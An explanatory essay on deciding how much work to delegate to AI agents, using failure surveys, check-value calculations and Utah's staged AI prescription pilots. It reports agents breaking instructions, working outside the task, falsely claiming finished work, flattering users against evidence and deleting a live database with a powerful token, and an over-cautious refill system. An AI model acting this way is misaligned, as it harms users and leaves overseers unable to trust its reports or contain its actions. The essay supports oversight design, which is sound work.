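About 2.7% of the posts describe a failure, but this isn't a failure rate, because the researchers counted posts, not tasks. They also left out cases in which an agent wasn't able to do the job, such as failing to solve a programming problem, so their list covers how agents behave while working and can't show what share of failed delegations comes from a lack of skill.

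In the summer of 2026 the researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents often. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure that the study covers, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them, and every kind had happened to at least one participant.

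How often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Agreeing with the user against the evidence made up 1.4% of the failures on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 people asked about it had experienced it. How often participants recalled a failure unprompted was also almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (−0.06). These numbers are rough, because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure and nearly half of all participants worked in software. But they give reason not to estimate how common a failure is from how often people complain about it.

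Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious. People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to go on delegating, perhaps because they had learned how to deal with it. But the study recruited frequent users, so anyone who gave up on agents after a serious failure was unlikely to take part.

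### Ability, instructions or supervision

The researchers classified failures by what the agent did, not by what the person delegating got wrong. Sorting them by cause takes some judgment, and several have more than one cause. The percentages below are shares of the failures reported on Reddit.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Test that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Misjudged ability to recognize when to ask, made worse by poor supervision of access and backups | A staged login problem with a powerful token within reach |
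| Klarna | Unclear instructions about what counted as good service | Separate scores for simple and difficult chats |
| Commonwealth Bank | Poor supervision of the results | None of the bot alone |
| Breaking an instruction or departing from a plan (24.5%) | Misjudged ability | Repeated runs with the usual instructions |
| Running on without progress (15.4%) | Poor supervision | Long tasks, including some that are impossible |
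| Falsely reporting what it did (10.3%) | Poor supervision, if nobody checks the work | Grading the work itself, not the summary |
| Working outside the task (7.5%) | Unclear instructions, or misjudged ability where the limits were explicit | Comparing everything the agent changed with the request |

Better testing would probably have predicted the frequent failures reported on Reddit. A trial of 59 tasks would very probably catch an agent that ignores an instruction on one task in twenty. The tester has to check the agent's steps as well as its final result, because an agent can break a rule and still produce a correct result. Testing would have helped Klarna only if the company had first decided how much quality mattered compared with cost.

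Ordinary testing would probably have missed the PocketOS failure, which required a login problem, a token with too much power and a live database within reach in the same session. A tester who thought of that combination beforehand could recreate it in a copy of the system with nothing valuable in it, and might need only a few dozen runs to see how the agent behaves. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." But Abdelwahab describes tests for Railway's own agent, and the command that deleted the data came from Cursor.

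Before Commonwealth Bank decided how many staff it could do without, it needed to track for some weeks how many calls still reached them and how long those calls took. Even a perfect test of how the voice bot handled calls would not have provided this information.

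## Setting and revising the limits of delegation

Many of the failures that users of AI agents report, such as ignored instructions and false claims of finished work, do little harm if someone notices them in time. Checking the work therefore lets a manager delegate more of it. But checks take time and miss some errors, so she has to allow for both when deciding what to delegate.

### What a check is worth

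In the delegation rule, a success is worth 1 and an undetected error costs *a*. Suppose someone checks every result, catches a share *d* of the errors, and spends *k* on each check in the same units. If the manager throws away any result that contains a caught error, so that it is worth 0, delegating is worth on average

*p* − *a*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − *k*.

Suppose an agent enters the correct date for 90% of contracts. Each correct entry saves $20, and each undetected wrong date costs $380, or 19 times as much. Without a check, delegating saves an average of $18 per contract but loses $38 to errors, for a net loss of $20. If a colleague catches 90% of the errors at a cost of $2 per contract, the loss from errors falls to $3.80, and delegating gains about $12 per contract.

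The table shows how the result changes if the colleague misses more errors at the same cost.

| Share of errors caught | Average value at 90% success | Success rate at which delegating breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| No check | −1.00 | 95% |
| 37% | −0.40 | 93% |
| 58% | 0 | 90% |
| 90% | +0.61 | 69% |

If a colleague caught only 37% of errors, about the share that one group of hurried managers found in the organization-chart experiment, this manager would lose money on every contract.

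If a check takes as long as the task itself, *k* is 1 and delegating never saves money, even when the checker catches every error, because *p* − 1 is never positive. This can easily happen with contracts. To be sure that no amendment changes the renewal date, the colleague has to read the whole contract, which is the job the manager wanted to avoid. The manager could have the agent quote the clause it relied on, so that the colleague only has to look up that clause. This check is quicker but catches fewer errors, because a colleague who reads only the quoted clause will miss any amendment the agent missed.

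Bara (2026) describes a related problem, the validation paradox, in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that use AI. Firms adopt AI to save their most skilled people's time, but checking its work takes the same skills. Bara also warns that reviewers who stop doing a task themselves gradually get worse at spotting errors in it. One way to estimate *d* is to plant known errors. If the colleague finds 18 out of 20, the best estimate is 90%, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 72%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, because a missed amendment is harder to spot than a date in the wrong format.

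An agent that passes the 95% threshold is worth using without checks if the only alternative is not to use it. It may still be worth more with checks. A check saves *a*(1 − *p*)*d* on average and costs *k*, so it pays for itself as long as

1 − *p* > *k* / (*ad*).

With the colleague who catches 90% of errors, the right-hand side is 0.1/17.1, or about 0.6%. So the manager should keep checking every contract until the agent gets more than 99.4% of them right.

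Checking a random sample is never the best way to catch errors, because its value falls between that of checking everything and that of checking nothing. It is mainly useful for detecting changes in the error rate.

### How hospitals entrust work to trainee doctors

Hospitals also have to decide how closely to supervise people whose abilities they don't yet know. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed making this decision separately for each "entrustable professional activity", a defined piece of work such as handing over a patient at the end of a shift. Many training programmes now use the idea. In the usual scheme, a trainee starts by watching, then does the activity with a supervisor in the room, later with one close enough to come when called, and eventually without supervision. At the last level she supervises others. The same trainee may admit patients with pneumonia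 on her own while a senior doctor still stands beside her when she inserts a central line.

Supervisors make many of these decisions during a shift, for one patient at a time. Before a trainee gets lasting permission, a committee usually reviews what several supervisors have seen. The committee considers her skill, whether she is honest about mistakes, and whether she calls for help when she needs it.

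Supervisors' ratings don't reliably predict how patients will do. In 2024 Bradley Gray and colleagues compared the end-of-training ratings of almost 7,000 American hospital doctors with how their patients later did. Patients of highly rated doctors were no less likely to die within seven days than those of low-rated doctors. But doctors who scored in the top quarter on the written certification exam had a seven-day death rate 8% lower than those in the bottom quarter. The ratings covered broad competencies, not whether a doctor could be trusted with a particular activity, and there is much less evidence on how that kind of judgment relates to patients' outcomes. All the doctors had finished training, so the study can't show how well supervisors hold back trainees who aren't ready.

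Pooling opinions makes ratings more consistent, though supervisors could still agree on the wrong things. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at about 0.60 in hospitals, as they do in ordinary jobs, the average rating from five supervisors would correlate at about 0.88 with the average from another five.

Entrustment can work even when forecasts are poor, because a trainee who moves up one level usually still has someone nearby who can notice a mistake and step in. In the formula, *d* stays high while *p* is uncertain. The forecast matters most when the trainee starts working unsupervised, because the hospital then gives up most of that protection.

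### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has set up similar stages for an AI system. In autumn 2026, it allowed a system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

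The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different details for pilots of this kind. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. Later reviews are weekly, followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, a company must show that physicians agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and that it missed no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as minors and pregnant women. After a severe adverse event, physicians must again approve every prescription.

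| | Trainee doctors | Nolla's system |
|---|---|---|
| What the permission covers | One activity for one person | One kind of treatment for every patient who qualifies |
| Closest supervision | Supervisor in the room | Physicians approve every prescription |
| Evidence for widening | Observations by several supervisors | Agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops |
| When a case is too hard | Trainee calls a supervisor | System passes the patient to a physician |

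The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to twelve months and to the services in a written proposal, which the parties can change only by signing an amendment.

Nolla has a financial reason to want lighter checks. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, which would probably not pay for two physicians to review each prescription. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, so independent checks matter more than usual. The state says that it verifies the key figures and that outside auditors examine the system's decisions.

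### What 100 and 500 clean cases would establish

By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 cases excludes failure rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 excludes rates above about 0.6%. This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 37% of errors, the same result is much weaker evidence.

| Cases without a detected error | Failure rate excluded if reviewers catch everything | Failure rate excluded if they catch 37% | Highest *a* at which unchecked use pays, if they catch everything |
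|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3.0% | Above 8.0% | About 33 |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | Above 1.6% | About 166 |

For a cream that irritates the skin until the patient stops using it, 100 cases without an error may be plenty. Missing a condition that should stop a prescription could do more harm, and few patients have such a condition, so few cases test for that error. If only 5 of the first 100 patients have one, catching all five rules out only miss rates above about 45%. Catching all 50 in a group of 50 such patients lowers that limit to about 6%. Simulated patients could provide the missing cases quickly, and the state says independent firms stress-test the systems' safeguards.

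Utah tolerates physician disagreement with up to 5% of prescriptions. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. The meaning of such figures depends partly on how often physicians disagree with each other.

### First results from an earlier pilot

An earlier Utah pilot provides some evidence about this. Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. Overall, 97% of the renewals had approval from at least one physician.

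The physicians therefore disagreed with each other on about 6% of the renewals. Even a system that made no mistakes could fail a 95% standard if only the first physician's opinion counted. A fairer test would compare how often the system disagrees with physicians to how often physicians disagree with each other. The two figures for Doctronic, 99.2% and 91%, may measure slightly different things, but the drop is a good reason to check a system's first real cases, regardless of its earlier test results.

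Doctronic's system declined to renew 28% of prescriptions and passed those cases to physicians, who thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious. A Doctronic founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That might save physicians time, but the 91% figure came from the more cautious version, so Doctronic would need new results for the adjusted one.

The state has also changed the rule for moving to the second stage. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications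 before that group can advance. If all 250 were free of errors, they would rule out failure rates above about 1.2% for the group. The system could then move to the second stage for common blood pressure drugs while physicians still approved every renewal of a rarer medicine.

These results measure agreement with Doctronic's own physicians, not patients' health, and the state has begun an independent review. Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A system could match a physician's decision on every refill without asking about new symptoms, as she might have done.

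### Two proposals for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues apply staged permission to AI agents and call it graduated authority. An agent with a short track record works under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, and gains freedom as its reputation improves. They warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so they would record what each agent has shown it can do instead of giving it a single score.

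They also recommend dividing a job until someone can verify each part. For the contracts, "find the renewal date" could become "list every document attached to this contract" and "give the date in the latest amendment". A colleague can check the list against the folder in seconds. This makes checking faster without skipping the amendments, as long as whoever divides the job remembers to include them.

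For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent access only to what a task requires, and only until the task ends. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent should receive even less access. A sudden fall in an agent's reputation would automatically cancel its permissions. Such limits would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent could not have used a token created for an unrelated purpose. These limits don't require anyone to predict an agent's mistakes. But they take effort to set up, and the researchers accept that the overhead may exceed the benefit for short, low-risk tasks. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test whether it reduces errors.

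Bara offers more specific rules for office teams. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easy the result is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. The team then uses a table to assign the task to one of four tiers or bar AI from it.

| Tier | What the AI does | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person do the task | As part of doing the work |
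| 2 | Produces the result | Full review before anyone uses it |
| 3 | Produces the result | A sample, starting at 20% |
| 4 | Works alone within set limits | Occasional audits and alerts |

A task can move up a tier only after at least three working cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third, with a low error rate and no critical errors. It moves down as soon as someone finds a critical error, and any team member can order this without approval. A named person is accountable for each result. Where an error would have serious legal or financial consequences, the task never moves above Tier 2, however good the AI's record.

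Moving up slowly and down quickly makes sense when an undetected error does far more harm than an unnecessary check. Counting cycles instead of tasks is harder to justify. A team that delegates two tasks per cycle could move from Tier 2 to Tier 3 after ten clean results, which exclude only failure rates above 26%. A team that delegates 100 tasks per cycle would need 500 results without a critical error. An agent that made such an error once in 100 tasks would almost never achieve that, even if the team could tolerate that rate.

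Bara acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework in a real team and that its thresholds are reasoned estimates. He illustrates it with an invented software team, which shows how the rules fit together but not whether they would lead to better decisions.

### Problems the manager did not foresee

All these rules require the manager to say what kind of task she is delegating, but she often has to give permission before she knows which problems will come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice mathematically. It distinguishes universal delegation, in which a person would let an agent decide any problem, from context-specific delegation, in which she only needs to expect good results on average over the problems likely to arise.

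Universal delegation requires a degree of trust that few managers have in even their best employee. If both parties want the same things, then whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity, such as next year's savings, to be at least *t*, she must come to expect that too, for any quantity and any value of *t*. If their aims may differ, she must also come to share the agent's preferences between options once she learns what it believes and wants.

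Context-specific delegation is less demanding, but superior knowledge alone doesn't justify it. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can first look inside another box, which rules out one of the three values. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her on average. But when the box is opened, Bob is equally likely to get 4 more than Alice or 3 less. He knows which before he chooses, and he chooses what is best for himself. Letting him decide is then worth only 1.92 to Alice, so she should decide for herself.

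An agent's tools also affect which problems it encounters. Suppose the manager's agent gains her 0.8 per contract when it can only read. If it can also email suppliers to resolve unclear terms, it might gain her 1.0 on 95 contracts out of 100. In the other five, a supplier disputes the terms and the agent agrees to something that costs her 20. Over 100 contracts, she would lose 5 instead of gaining 80, even though the agent reads contracts just as well as before. She could keep much of the benefit by letting it draft emails for a person to send.

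Herrmann and colleagues support their conclusions with proofs, small worked examples and preliminary simulations. They note that a person can learn by trial and error when to delegate, but that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

### The same contracts for a new employee and an AI agent

The manager can now decide what to give the new employee and the agent. Suppose she receives 50 supplier contracts a month: 40 typed and 10 scans with handwritten amendments. A correct entry still saves her $20, and her colleague catches 90% of errors for $2 per contract.

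The new employee did well in a structured interview and then read ten contracts correctly in a work sample. Ten successes rule out only success rates below about 74%. If his rate is 74% and the colleague checks everything, his work is still worth +0.15 per contract where an error costs $380, but −1.92 where it costs $1,980. The manager therefore starts him on the ordinary contracts, with every entry checked, and keeps those with more costly errors for experienced staff.

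With this check, work on the expensive contracts breaks even at a success rate of about 92%. He can show that he exceeds that rate by reading 35 contracts in a row without an error, which takes about a month. She might reasonably move faster if he asks sensible questions about the scans. She can also find out why he made a mistake. If he didn't know that amendments could be on the back page, telling him once will probably prevent the same mistake in other contracts.

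In her test, the agent read 100 typed contracts and 100 scans, and got 99 of the typed contracts and 79 of the scans right. If those rates are accurate, its work has the following values per contract.

| Contract | Cost of an error | Without a check | With a check | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | $20 | +0.98 | +0.89 | Agent alone |
| Typed | $380 | +0.80 | +0.87 | Agent, with every entry checked |
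| Typed | $1,980 | 0 | +0.79 | Agent, with every entry checked |
| Scanned | $380 | −3.20 | +0.29 | Staff, until the check proves good enough |
| Scanned | $1,980 | −20.00 | −1.39 | Staff |

Checks also protect her if the test made the agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that made one error in 100 on the test could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, she would lose about 3.7 on each expensive typed contract without a check, but still gain almost 0.4 with one. The ordinary scans are worth giving to the agent only if her colleague catches at least 83% of its errors on them. Handwriting may make those errors harder to spot, so she should first plant errors in some scans and see how many he finds.

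She lets the agent read one folder and write to a draft table, but not send emails or change the firm's records. When she widens its limits, she should change one thing at a time. If she gives it scans and email access in the same week, she won't know which caused any new errors.

She should also decide in advance how many results she needs, and count all of them. To show that an agent's success rate on scans exceeds 95%, she needs 59 results without an error, 93 if she allows one error, or 124 if she allows two. She must not restart the count after each failure and wait for a clean run. An agent that fails 8% of the time would take about 1,700 contracts on average to produce 59 successes in a row, even if it never improved.

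Each month she reads a small sample of the low-value contracts that nobody otherwise checks. If she reads eight and the agent's failure rate has risen to 10%, she still has a 43% chance of seeing no errors. She therefore keeps the 200 test contracts with their correct answers and runs the agent on them whenever the supplier announces a new version, and once a month to catch unannounced changes. She can reuse the same test if the agent keeps no memory between sessions, whereas an employee would remember the answers.

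After an update, she compares the results contract by contract, because the average can improve even if the agent makes new errors. The saved contracts can't show how the agent handles new layouts, so for a while her colleague also checks everything it does, including the cheap contracts. Checking 59 of them costs $118, less than a third of one late fee. If the supplier updates the agent every few weeks, the full checking may never end, and she should include its cost when she decides whether to renew the licence.

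She handles a change in the employee's role similarly. If she asks him to negotiate renewals, she sits in on his first negotiations and limits what he can agree to alone. She raises that limit as the results come in. If she wants the agent to negotiate too, she starts by having it draft proposals for someone else to send.

When the German contracts arrive, neither record is enough. The employee will probably tell her if he can't read German. The agent may fill in the table whether or not it can read them, so she has a German-speaking colleague check its first entries against the contracts and the master agreement in the other folder.
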